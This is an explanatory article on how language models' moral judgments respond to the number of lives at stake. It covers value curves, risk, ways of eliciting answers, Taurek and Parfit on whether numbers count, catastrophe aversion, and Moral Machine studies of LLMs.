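# How language models value lives: numbers, risk and scope sensitivity in moral choices

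## What it means for a judgment to follow the numbers

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer written questions. Some of those questions now bear on people's lives. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) lists medical triage, scoring grant applications and advising on charitable giving among the models' uses. Researchers have begun to measure whether, and by how much, a model's answer changes when the number of people at risk changes, a property usually called scope sensitivity.

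Suppose a flood has cut off a village that a rescue team can still reach. An emergency planner describes the situation to a model and asks how important it is to send the team. In otherwise identical versions of the message, one person, 10 people or 1,000 people are waiting for help. A last version keeps the 1,000 people but gives the team only a 50% chance of arriving in time, and everyone dies if it is late. Should the answer for 1,000 people be a thousand times as strong as the answer for one, or merely stronger? Should the 50% chance cut it in half? People disagree, but one can measure what a model does without settling these questions, given a precise description of the ways an answer can change with the number.

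### Four response patterns

The value function v(n) is the worth of saving n lives, as inferred from a chooser's behaviour, on a scale where saving one life is worth 1. It can take four shapes that are easy to confuse.

If v(n) is constant, the judgment does not depend on the number, so the village of 1,000 gets the same answer as the village of one. This is the extreme form of scope insensitivity, a term that also covers answers that change only a little when the number changes greatly.

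If a model prefers saving more people to saving fewer, the value v(n) it assigns to saving n people increases with n. Any increasing function fits this preference, because the preference only ranks the outcomes and doesn't specify how much better one is than another. Saving 1,000 people could be worth slightly more than saving 100, or a million times more.

Diminishing sensitivity is the narrower idea that each additional life adds value, but less than the one before. The standard formula for the value of saving n lives is v(n) = n^α, with α between 0 and 1. *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) gives the same curve for human aid as R = X × N^b, where X is the response to one victim, N is the number of victims and b is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the curve is a square root, and saving 100 people is worth ten times as much as saving one.

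When value rises in proportion, v(n) = n, and the thousandth life adds exactly as much as the first.

| Pattern | Formula | 1 life | 10 lives | 100 lives | 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response to number | v(n) = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More preferred to fewer | any increasing v(n), for example | 1 | 2 | 50 | 51 |
| Diminishing sensitivity | v(n) = n^0.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Diminishing sensitivity, flatter | v(n) = n^0.32 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
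| In proportion | v(n) = n | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The exponent of 0.32 comes from experiments on people by Summers, Slovic, Hine and Zuliani, cited in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. In those experiments, the perceived size of a war's death toll followed a power curve with that exponent. Judging how large a loss seems is a different task from deciding whom to rescue, but the figure gives an idea of how flat a human curve can be.

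The patterns are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same choices. If a model must choose between a sure rescue of 10 people and a sure rescue of 1,000, every increasing curve in the table favors the 1,000. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) scores models on cases such as one person against two and one against five, dividing the extra lives a model saved by the extra lives it could have saved. A model that always picks the larger group scores a perfect 1, whether its curve is a square root or a straight line.

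*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring how strongly a model responds to the numbers. In the study's cases, saving some people means sacrificing others, and a fitted line shows how a model's likelihood of acting changes as the number saved rises relative to the number sacrificed. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, a model that reads both images and text, had a slope near zero, so its decisions hardly changed. Gemini-2.5-flash had a steep and stable slope. The slope measures the response to ratios, however, so saving 20 lives by sacrificing 10 counts the same as saving 2 by sacrificing 1.

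Answers can also fall as the number rises, which none of the four formulas allows. Dickert and colleagues use a separate curve, R = X × N^−b, to describe a collapse of compassion in large disasters. Raiyan found that language models with a budget of $5 gave an average of $3.29 when there was one victim and $2.38 when there were three million. Raiyan describes this as diminishing sensitivity, but a model with diminishing sensitivity would still give more for three million victims than for one, though not much more.

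### Adding a chance of failure

The expected number of lives saved is the number saved in each outcome times that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes. For the village of 1,000 and the team with a 50% chance, that is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500. If the same team could instead save 400 people elsewhere for certain, a chooser with v(n) = n who takes the probability at face value compares 500 with 400 and sends the team to the village. A chooser with a square-root curve values the gamble at 0.5 × √1,000, or about 15.8, and the sure rescue at √400 = 20, so this chooser sends the team to the 400. The same chooser would prefer any sure rescue of more than 250 people to the gamble. This chooser is risk-averse, which means preferring a sure rescue to a gamble with the same expected number of lives saved.

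The same decision can also result from how a chooser treats probability. People do not always treat a stated 50% as one half, and a model may not either. A probability-weighting function w(p) gives the weight that a stated probability p has in a chooser's behaviour, and the gamble is then worth w(p) × v(n). If w(0.5) were 0.38, a chooser with v(n) = n would value the gamble at 380 and take the 400 sure lives. A single choice therefore cannot show whether caution comes from how the chooser values lives or from how it weights probability. Separating the two takes many choices in which both the number of lives and the probability vary.

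### How researchers question a model

The most common method is the forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a model two descriptions of the state of the world, labeled A and B, ask which it would prefer, and allow only a letter as the answer. They repeat the question with the options in both orders and count the answers. The share of answers choosing each outcome is its choice probability, and they use many of these probabilities to compute a value for each outcome. For numbers of lives, a logarithmic curve often fits these values well.

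Forcing a model to choose hides any indifference between the options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. Those comparisons didn't involve numbers of lives, but a forced choice between saving 10 people and saving 11 could conceal the same lack of a firm preference. It is unsettled how much forced choice distorts answers in general. *GYROval* (2026) contrasts one earlier study, in which models' multiple-choice answers drifted towards random after correction for order and labels, with another in which cultural effects grew stronger once the fixed options were removed.

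On a rating scale, the model instead gives a number, say from 0 to 100, and needs to see only one case at a time. In a donation task, it decides how much money to give. Raiyan's models could give whole dollars from $0 to $5, and then rated feelings such as distress and sympathy from 1 to 7. With free text, the model answers in its own words, and a person or a second model then has to work out what it decided. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried this on twenty moral dilemmas. Two families of judge models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. The free-text decisions also correlated strongly with graded ratings of the same dilemmas (median 0.87), so the form of the question does not entirely determine the answer.

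Question wording and answer order can still matter a great deal in a particular case, though. Huang also asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, while varying which answer came first. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off showed a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last, although some of the planned answers were missing. Averaging the results from both orders cancels a bias towards a position, but it also means that a model that always answers "A" ends up at exactly 50%, which looks like indifference between the two rescues.

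Each question has to be repeated because a model's output is partly random. The program computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one, using a setting called temperature. Near 0 it almost always takes the likeliest word, and at 1 it draws according to the computed probabilities. At temperature 0, a model that leans 55 to 45 towards saving 100 people over saving 90 looks just as decided as one that leans 99 to 1, so the answers don't show how strong the preference is. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, use three wordings of each question, two orders and ten repeats, which makes 60 answers per scenario, all at temperature 1. Raiyan ran each condition three times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. Such repeats make the estimate for one model on one scenario steadier, but they don't count as extra respondents. Huang,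 for example, has 1.35 million answers but bases the error margins on at most 18 dilemmas.

Even at a fixed temperature, how often a model chooses an option depends on both how much it values that option and how decisive it is. Huang ran every model at temperature 1, yet as the models' graded opinions shifted, some switched abruptly from one option to the other while others changed gradually. A steep change in choices as the number of lives grows may therefore reflect either a large difference in value or a tendency to pick the same option almost every time, even when the difference is small.

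A model's answers can also depend on whether it is a base model, trained only to continue text, or a post-trained model, trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Comparing the two can suggest which stage of training a response comes from. In Raiyan's donation task, the post-trained version of LLaMA 3 70B gave a named victim the full $5.00 and an anonymous statistical group $4.01, while the base version gave $3.11 and $2.25. The comparison is loose because the two versions may differ in more than that training, and base models often fail to answer in the required format.

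Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. The evidence on whether it matters is mixed. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations on life-and-death dilemmas and found that reasoning models came closer to human preferences, with the larger gain among small models. Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences. One difficulty is that turning on reasoning mode does not guarantee that a model reasons. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning on 99.1% of Huang's calls. The content of the reasoning also matters. In Raiyan's experiments, a plain instruction to think step by step widened the gap between named and statistical victims, while an instruction to reason about lives saved per dollar removed it.

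### Why one model can produce several curves

If a model's marks were proportional to the number of lives, and it gave 1,000 lives the top mark on a whole-number scale from 0 to 100, it would give 10 lives a 1 and one life a 0.1, which rounds to 0. But a model shown only the single-person case, with no hint that a 1,000-person case exists, has no reason to answer 0. It will probably give a high mark, which leaves little room for higher marks when more lives are at stake. The fitted curve therefore bends partly because the scale stops at 100.

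Donations have a tighter limit, because with six possible amounts, nobody can give a thousand times as much for a thousand people. Two of Raiyan's models gave the full $5 on every trial of the basic experiment, whoever the victims were. How much people give also depends on what they think the money will achieve. Dickert and colleagues note that the 2010 earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in aid, while that year's flood in Pakistan affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion. They warn against inferring the value of a life from those sums, because the same amount of aid may have achieved more in Pakistan.

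In a choice, a model sees both numbers and only has to pick the better option, so a small difference in value can settle it completely. Research on money shows that ratings and choices can give different results. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine post-trained models how winning or losing small sums would feel. When the models rated one sum at a time, the curves relating ratings to sums had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37, close to a step. In the two models that also rated the sums side by side, the curve became nearly straight. When the same nine models chose between a gamble and a sure amount, five took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials in which it had the higher expected value.

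People's choices about saving lives can also depart from the rule they endorse. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 participants how donations should grow with the number of people in need, and most favoured a proportional increase. Most of those who then chose between two food programmes preferred the one that saved 102 of 115 people to the one that saved 105 of 247.

A fitted curve summarises how a model answered one kind of question, and a good fit shows only that those answers are consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues take their curves as a sign of "genuine internal utilities". They point out that in open-ended questions the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time, and that simple predictors trained on a network's internal activity could recover the fitted values. Marks and Vollberg claim only a mapping from questions to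 answers, and suggest that a model constructs its valuation when someone asks for it. The shifts in their exponents support that more cautious reading, at least for money. The internal evidence is suggestive, but a network must contain information that predicts its answer before it gives that answer, whether the model cares about the people in the village or has only learned which reply usually follows such a question.

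## Whether value should rise in proportion to the number of lives

Calling a flat or bending curve a mistake requires a standard. The usual standard is proportionality, under which saving 1,000 people should count 1,000 times as much as saving one. The argument for it has three premises: each life counts equally, the value of saving a life does not depend on how many other people survive, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it. If each life is worth 1, then n lives are worth n.

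Few people dispute that lives have equal value, other things being equal, a qualification that allows for cases such as a researcher on the verge of a cure. But equality alone does not imply that value rises in proportion to the number of lives. It requires only that swapping one stranger for another leaves the value unchanged, and a square-root curve meets that requirement because it depends only on how many people are saved. The curve instead violates the independence premise. Rescuing one person alone adds 1, while adding the same person to a rescue of 99 others adds √100 − √99, or about 0.05. Since nothing about that person has changed, a defender of the curve has to explain why saving them is worth about a twentieth as much when 99 others are also saved.

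### Taurek's coin and Parfit's reply

The philosopher John Taurek argues against the premise that the value of lives adds up. In the main example of his *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he owns a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, and five others need a fifth each. Most people think he ought to save the five. Taurek thinks that, if he has no special tie to any of the six, he should flip a coin to give each of them an even chance. He would do the same if there were fifty people to save instead of five.

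In part of his case, Taurek supposes that the drug belongs to the one person, whom he calls David. Hardly anyone thinks David must give it up and die. If somebody tells him that five deaths are worse than one, David can ask "Worse for whom?" For each of the six people, the worse outcome is the one in which they die. Taurek then argues that if David may save himself, another owner of the drug may save David instead of the five, so no outsider has a duty to save the five.

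He also objects to adding up losses across people. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one, because five are worth five times as much to him. He does not value people this way. A person's death matters to him mainly because of what that person loses, and no one person loses five lives. Similarly, when many people each have a minor headache, none of them experiences a migraine.

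A year later Parfit replied to each argument in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978). He calls David's permission agent-relative, meaning that it allows David to save himself but does not extend to a bystander who has nothing to lose. Many people think someone may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. If a bystander shared such permissions, he could save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepts this consequence. Parfit expects that almost nobody else will, and it does seem too implausible for an argument meant to start from common opinion.

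Parfit starts his argument about sums with a single life. A person who has fifty headaches suffers more than a person who has one, and "more" has the same familiar meaning when fifty people have one headache each. If a total were real only when somebody felt it, we could also require that they feel it all at one moment, and then even one person's headaches over a year would not add up. This is a good answer to the complaint that the total makes no sense, but a weaker answer to David, who gets nothing from the survival of the five. A person who puts up with fifty headaches may at least benefit from doing so.

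Parfit also grants that flipping a coin has some value, because it gives the one person a chance, but he thinks the loss of the five outweighs it. He denies that saving the larger group shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." To justify saving five people over one, though, he needs value only to rise with the number of lives, not necessarily in proportion to it. He describes comparisons of suffering as rough even in principle, which gives little support to an exact ratio of five to one.

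Taurek's view has trouble with overlapping groups, as he concedes in a footnote. Suppose a rescuer can save only Ann, both Ann and Bob, or only Carl. Saving Ann and Bob is plainly better than saving Ann alone. Yet by Taurek's reasoning, the rescuer should toss a coin to choose between Ann and Carl, and also to choose between the pair and Carl, as if Bob made no difference. Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that the view leads to inconsistent choices and that this is a good reason to reject it.

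Taurek accepts that numbers can matter in public rescues. In his example, a volcano threatens many people at the north end of an island and a handful at the south, and a Coast Guard captain has one ship. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to sail north, because everyone with a claim on the ship could have agreed beforehand to a policy of saving the most people. If the groups are five and one, and nobody knows which group they will be in, that policy gives each person a five in six chance of rescue, while a coin toss gives one in two. The justification fails if the southerners already know that they live in the south. Still, a language model that helps a public hospital with triage is closer to the captain than to someone deciding who gets a drug they own.

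### Views that let numbers count only sometimes

*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* rejects Taurek's claim that numbers do not count, but still allows a coin toss between a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001, because in that case the moral value of tossing the coin may exceed that of saving one more person. Someone who holds this view can value lives in exact proportion to their number and still have no firm preference when two groups are nearly equal.

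Other views, which philosophers call limited aggregation, restrict how harms to different people can be added together, depending on the size of each harm. Many people would save one person from agony rather than spare any number of people a minor pain. Parfit considers how to explain this while still adding harms together, and suggests that the urgency of a person's claim need not match the badness of the outcome. A million minor pains could then be worse in total than one person's agony, even though the person in agony has the stronger claim to help. These views matter when a model weighs deaths against headaches. When everyone at risk faces death, the harms are equal, and under Parfit's version a rescuer should help a million people rather than one.

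Comparing people's losses one against one, without adding them up, does not work well because it can rank arrangements in a circle. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) gives an example with three people, Tom, Dick and Harriet, whose levels of well-being are 1, 2 and 3 in arrangement A, 3, 1 and 2 in B, and 2, 3 and 1 in C. An impartial observer would call A and B equally good. But in a move from A to B, Tom gains 2 and the others lose 1 each, so a rule that avoids the largest individual loss favours B. By the same rule, C beats B and A beats C.

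### Cutting the same rescues into groups

If the value of a rescue rises less than proportionally with the number of lives saved, the total value depends on how the rescues are grouped. This is a problem even for people who agree that numbers count. Suppose a planner scores each rescue of n people with v(n) = √n and adds up the scores. One rescue of 100 people scores 10, while 100 rescues of one person each score 100 in total, although both save 100 lives.

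| Plan | People saved | Score, rescue by rescue | Score of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rescues of one person | 10 | 10 × √1 = 10 | √10 = 3.2 |
| One rescue of fifty people | 50 | √50 = 7.1 | √50 = 7.1 |
| Fifty rescues of one person | 50 | 50 × √1 = 50 | √50 = 7.1 |

If the value of each rescue is the square root of the number of people it saves, and the values of separate rescues are added up, then saving fifty people in one boat is worth 7.1, while saving the same fifty in fifty boats is worth 50. Saving ten people one at a time is worth 10, which is more than saving fifty together. The total stays the same for every possible grouping only if v(a + b) = v(a) + v(b), where v(n) is the value of saving n people in one rescue. Adding one person at a time then gives v(n) = n × v(1), a straight line, so value rises in proportion to the number of lives.

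The planner can reply that the curve should apply to the total number of lives saved, not to each rescue separately. That puts the plans in the right order, as the last column shows, but the planner must still choose a period over which to count the total. If the service has already saved 10,000 people this year, saving one more adds √10,001 − √10,000, or about 0.005. If the count restarts in January, the first person saved in the new year adds 1, which is two hundred times as much. The value of saving someone therefore depends on people whom the decision does not affect. Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016), report that many scholars find this dependence troubling in any rule for judging public policy.

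The dispute has no practical effect when every option is certain and only the total number of lives saved matters, because any increasing curve puts the options in the same order. It matters when a planner weighs lives against money or when a rescue may fail.

### A bending curve and caution

A gamble that saves n people with probability p, and nobody otherwise, saves the same expected number of lives as a sure rescue of pn people. If the value of saving n lives is v(n) = n^α, the gamble is worth p × n^α and the sure rescue is worth p^α × n^α. When α is below 1, p^α is larger than p for every probability between 0 and 1, so the sure rescue is always worth more. A chooser who values lives this way and weights outcomes by their stated probabilities is therefore risk-averse. The gamble is worth the same as a sure rescue of p^(1/α) × n people. With the exponent of 0.32 from the human judgments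 of war deaths, a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth the same as a sure rescue of about 115. With a square root (α = 0.5), the equivalent sure rescue is 250 people.

That much caution is hard to defend by appeal to the value of the villagers' lives. Suppose the same 1,000 villagers are at risk under both plans, and they draw lots for the sure plan's 300 seats. The square-root planner chooses the sure plan, since 300 is more than 250. Yet each villager has a 30% chance of living under the sure plan and a 50% chance under the gamble. The planner, acting on the villagers' behalf, overrides the choice all 1,000 would make if survival were all they cared about.

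### Can it be right to fear catastrophes more?

One possible defence is that large disasters are bad out of proportion to their death tolls. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for avoiding the chance that many people die together, even when the expected number of deaths stays the same. When the number of people at risk is fixed, the square-root planner has this preference because the curve gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

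Some examples support giving large losses more than proportional weight. The US President and Vice President do not fly together, since losing both at once would leave the country without its leaders. Rheinberger and Treich also describe three problems that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares, each with an expected toll of 200 deaths: a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, an even chance of 400 deaths, and 200 certain deaths. Sunstein would deal with the first before the others, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people.

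But the extra harm in these examples comes from the deaths' effects on other people, and such effects can also make total harm rise less than in proportion to the number of deaths. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which. Each person has the same chance of survival however they divide themselves. Schelling would have them fly together, because that nearly removes the chance that some of them will be left grieving for the others. A planner can count a collapsed government or a grieving child as a separate harm and still value the lives themselves in proportion to their number.

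That leaves aversion to deaths occurring together among interchangeable strangers, which has little support in ordinary moral theories. Rheinberger and Treich compare a coin toss that decides whether two people both live or both die with one that decides which of the two lives. Utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, ranks the two tosses equally. So do the standard forms of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. A rule that ranks them differently must let the value of one person's survival depend on what happens to the other. If it penalizes unequal outcomes, it ranks the first toss higher, even though that is the more catastrophic option. Catastrophe aversion is also uncommon in surveys. Of the 19 results on human lives that Rheinberger and Treich collect, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic option and only three show them avoiding it.

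Fairness adds a further difficulty. Keeney, in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), considered a preference for balancing risk evenly across individuals, and showed that anyone whose utility function over the number of deaths has this preference must be risk-prone, and that aversion to catastrophes conflicts with it. Two people are enough to see why. Let their independent risks of dying be p and q, and let f(d) be the value of an outcome with d deaths. The expected value is

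(1 − p − q) f(0) + (p + q) f(1) + pq [f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2)].

Moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one leaves the expected number of deaths, p + q, unchanged but raises pq, the chance that both die. If risks of 1/2 and 1/4 both become 3/8, the expected number of deaths stays at 0.75, but the chance that both die rises from 12.5% to 14.1% and the chance that nobody dies rises from 37.5% to 39.1%. The even split is therefore better only if the second death does less harm than the first. A catastrophe-averse planner counts the second death as more harmful than the first, so this planner must prefer the uneven split. A planner who values lives in proportion to their number counts both deaths equally and is indifferent.

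Keeney's theorem proves less than it seems to. *Equity in Risk Bearing* (Broome, 1982) objects that utility functions of this kind are incompatible with valuing fairness, so the conclusion about risk-proneness does not follow. A planner can value sharing risks fairly for its own sake without thinking that a second death matters less than a first. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) points out that the theorem also needs independent risks, whereas hurricanes and industrial accidents strike many people at once. The paper gives a case in which two people each face a risk of 3/8 but never die together, which is both fairer and less catastrophic than the uneven independent risks. Keeney's result thus shows that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risks fairly in some situations, but it does not refute catastrophe aversion.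 The stronger objection is still that the villagers would all refuse the caution exercised for their sake.

### Flat answers that need no excuse

Someone who values lives in exact proportion to their number can still give the same amount however many people need help. Suppose $5 buys medicine for one person. It does the same good whether one person is ill or three million are, so a donor with $5 has no reason to give more in the larger emergency. The relevant number is how many people the money helps, but experiments often vary how many need help instead. In Raiyan's experiment, models donated less as the number of victims rose, which is odd but doesn't necessarily mean that they valued the larger group less.

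Doubt about whether the help will work has a similar effect. A charity that promises to save 10 people may seem 90% likely to succeed, and one that promises to save 1,000 only 10% likely. The expected lives saved are then 9 and 100, so a proportional response grows about elevenfold while the stated number grows a hundredfold. Rheinberger and Treich suspect that people in such studies sometimes replace the stated probabilities with their own. Answer scales that stop at 100 also flatten the response, for the reason given earlier. An experimenter can remove much of this ambiguity by stating how many people each option saves, how likely each is to work and that they cost the same.

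### Which answers are mistakes

With those details fixed, some answers are wrong on every view discussed here. One is to rate a rescue lower because it saves an additional person without making anyone worse off. Even Taurek would not do that, since he cares about each person in danger. Another is to change the verdict on the same fifty survivors because the prompt lists them as fifty rescues instead of one, or swaps the order of the options. None of these views supports a consistent preference for the smaller of two groups of strangers either. Taurek permits an owner to favour a friend, but says that a preference among strangers is arbitrary unless there is a reason for it.

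Other answers are mistakes only if one accepts more of the argument. Choosing to save 300 people for certain over an even chance of saving 1,000 is wrong if value is proportional to the number of lives, though permissible for a planner who is averse to catastrophes. Indifference between saving 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001 is an error for a strict maximiser of lives saved, but not for someone who gives fairness some weight. A model that chooses fifty people over one only half the time gives the same answers as someone who follows Taurek and flips a coin, though most ethicists would count this as a failure. To distinguish Taurek's view from inattention to the numbers, an experimenter would also have to ask about overlapping groups and check whether the model reliably prefers saving Ann and Bob to saving Ann alone.

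## Choosing the larger group in self-driving car dilemmas

The simplest way to test whether a language model responds to numbers is to make it choose between a larger and a smaller group of strangers. Many of the largest such tests use dilemmas about self-driving cars that researchers first wrote for people. In 2016 a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided which of two groups a car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million of these decisions, from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

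### How the dilemmas work

In each dilemma the car either stays on course or swerves. One choice kills a group of one to five characters and spares another group, and the other does the reverse. The visitor has to pick one, and the outcome of each choice is certain. The 20 kinds of character include a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

The experiment covers nine factors. Six describe the two groups: how many characters they contain, whether they are humans or pets, and their age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The other three describe the situation: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. A full session has 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six group factors and one that the program generates entirely at random. The program also varies the three situational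 factors at random.

For a number dilemma, the program creates two identical groups of up to four characters, then adds characters to one group, up to a total of five in that group. For example, one group might be a doctor and a boy, and the other a doctor, a boy and a woman. In the dilemmas about age or gender, the two groups are always the same size. This largely separates the effect of number from the effect of who the people are. However, a difference of four always means one against five, whereas a difference of one can mean anything from one against two to four against five. The added characters can also be pets. If every kind of character is equally likely, a single added character is a dog or a cat one time in ten.

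### Calculating the effect of number

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the average change in the probability that a group survives when one of its features changes. For number, the change is from being the smaller group to being the larger one:

AMCE = Σ P(r) × [P(survives | larger, r) − P(survives | smaller, r)]

Here r is one combination of the other features, such as pedestrians who are crossing legally and whom the car can spare only by swerving. P(r) is the weight of that combination, and the sum runs over all of them. With invented answers and only one other feature, the calculation looks like this:

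| The larger group survives if the car | Dilemmas | Larger group survives | Smaller group survives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays on course | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.60 |
| swerves | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 200 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 |

The same 200 answers can also be used to calculate the effect of staying on course. If the car stays on course, the larger group survives in the first row and the smaller group survives in the second. These groups survive in 80 + 30 = 110 answers, or 55%, and the other groups survive in 45%, so the effect of staying is 0.10. Because the larger group is on each side equally often, a preference for staying on course cannot be mistaken for a preference for larger groups. The real site showed dilemmas without traffic signals more often than ones with them, and Awad and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this.

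Exactly one group survives each dilemma. If the larger group survives with probability P, the smaller one survives with probability 1 − P, and the effect is 2P − 1. An effect of 0 means choosing the larger group half the time, 0.5 means choosing it 75% of the time, and 1 means always choosing it.

An effect of 0.5 can have several causes, though. Everyone might pick the larger group three times out of four, or half of the people might always pick it while the other half choose at random. A single person who consistently prefers to save more people can also produce an effect of 0.5 if they give another rule priority. For example, they might always spare pedestrians who cross legally, and save the larger group whenever that rule doesn't decide the outcome. If the rule decides half of the dilemmas, and favors the larger group in half of those, the larger group survives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 =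 75% of the time.

### How strongly people favour the larger group

People's three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues report an effect of 0.49 for age. They show the effect of number as a bar without giving its value, but it ranks between age and species, and their plot of country averages uses a scale from 0.4 to 0.6. A worldwide effect slightly above 0.5 would fit both the ranking and the scale, and would mean that people spared the larger group in roughly three out of four dilemmas.

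The same chart splits the effect by the number of extra characters, from one to four, with about 1.5 million decisions for each. The effect rises with the number of extras, so people do respond to how many more they can save, but the response flattens quickly. The value for two extras matches the overall average, whereas equal steps would put the average halfway between the values for two and three. The step from one extra to two must therefore add more than the next two steps combined.

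This is only a rough human scope curve. It plots how often people choose the larger group, which cannot exceed 100%, so it would have to flatten eventually even if every life had the same value. The ratio between the groups also changes along the curve, since four extra characters always make the larger group five times the size of the smaller one, while one extra may make it only a quarter larger. If people gave pets no weight, including them would lower the effect of a single extra character by about a tenth.

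Forcing people to choose may make them appear to have preferences they don't hold. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format is why people seemed to want cars to kill men rather than women, or the poor rather than the rich. The website also offered sliders whose midpoint meant treating both sides equally. The slider answers still clearly favoured saving more lives, according to *How morally egalitarian are we?*, a report on the dispute in the magazine Cosmos. This gives the preference for saving more lives some support, but each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices, so anyone who left it alone repeated those choices.

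The visitors were not typical of the world's population either. Most of those who completed the optional survey were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data, the strongest effects barely changed. Differences between countries were larger, and people in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group.

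### The first tests of language models

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) turned the pictures into text. Each prompt describes two cases and lists who dies and who survives in each, and the model must answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". The lists name the characters, for example two elderly men and an elderly woman, without giving a total, so a model has to count them to compare the sizes of the groups.

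Of the four models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 favoured the larger group, while Google's PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller one. Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain its choices in simple cases where both groups were pedestrians, there were no traffic signals and the car went straight ahead. After choosing to save the smaller group, it often wrote that this would result in fewer deaths. It gave the same reason when the groups were equal in size. These explanations make it unlikely that PaLM 2 preferred to save fewer people. It may have miscounted, confused those who die with those who survive, or added a stock reason to a choice that depended on something else.

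A much larger comparison followed in November 2024, when *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) covered 52 models. Many of them had a number effect above 0.5. The last column of the table converts each effect into the share of number dilemmas in which the model spared the larger group.

| Model or family | Effect of number | Larger group spared |
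|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | about 1.0 | about 100% |
| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | above 95% |
| Mistral, Command R+ | 0.9 | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.8 | above 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 85% |
| Gemini | 0.4 to 0.8 | 70% to 90% |
| Most Llama models | 0.2 to 0.9 | 60% to 95% |
| PaLM 2, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | 35% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | −0.4 | 30% |

Apart from PaLM 2, the models at the bottom are small, with two to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). PaLM 2's explanations are a reason to suspect that the small models were confused too, but nobody asked those models to explain their choices.

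Several models chose the larger group far more consistently than people did. The size of the gap is less clear because bin Ahmad and Takemoto give the human effect as 0.6 in some comparisons and 0.7 in others, both higher than the original charts suggest. GPT-4's effect is larger than all of these figures, while GPT-4o's, at 0.7, may match or exceed the human effect.

The study attributes the strong effects to a utilitarian bias, probably from Western training data, but did not test that explanation. A simpler explanation is that the human figure combines many people's choices, while the model's figure comes from a single chooser. If three in four people prefer to save the larger group, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 1.0, even though it puts no more weight on numbers than the majority does. The format may also contribute. Language models had only the written description,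 whereas people on the website mostly looked at pictures, and those who opened the written description generally showed larger effects.

### Larger models and reasoning

Takemoto's 2026 study of 75 configurations combines all nine factors into one score. For each model it takes the nine effects a₁ to a₉, compares them with the human effects h₁ to h₉, and computes the distance

D = √[(a₁ − h₁)² + (a₂ − h₂)² + … + (a₉ − h₉)²].

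The models range from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters, although the sizes of the proprietary models are outside estimates. A model's distance from people is proportional to its size raised to the power −0.10, so a model with ten times as many parameters is expected to have a distance about 21% smaller (10^−0.10 ≈ 0.79). Size accounts for half of the variation in distance between models on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.50).

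In Takemoto's fitted equation, turning on reasoning mode multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.156 + 0.057 × log₁₀ size), where size is in billions of parameters. This shortens the distance by about 30% for a model with one billion parameters and 9% for one with 100 billion. The predicted benefit disappears at around 550 billion.

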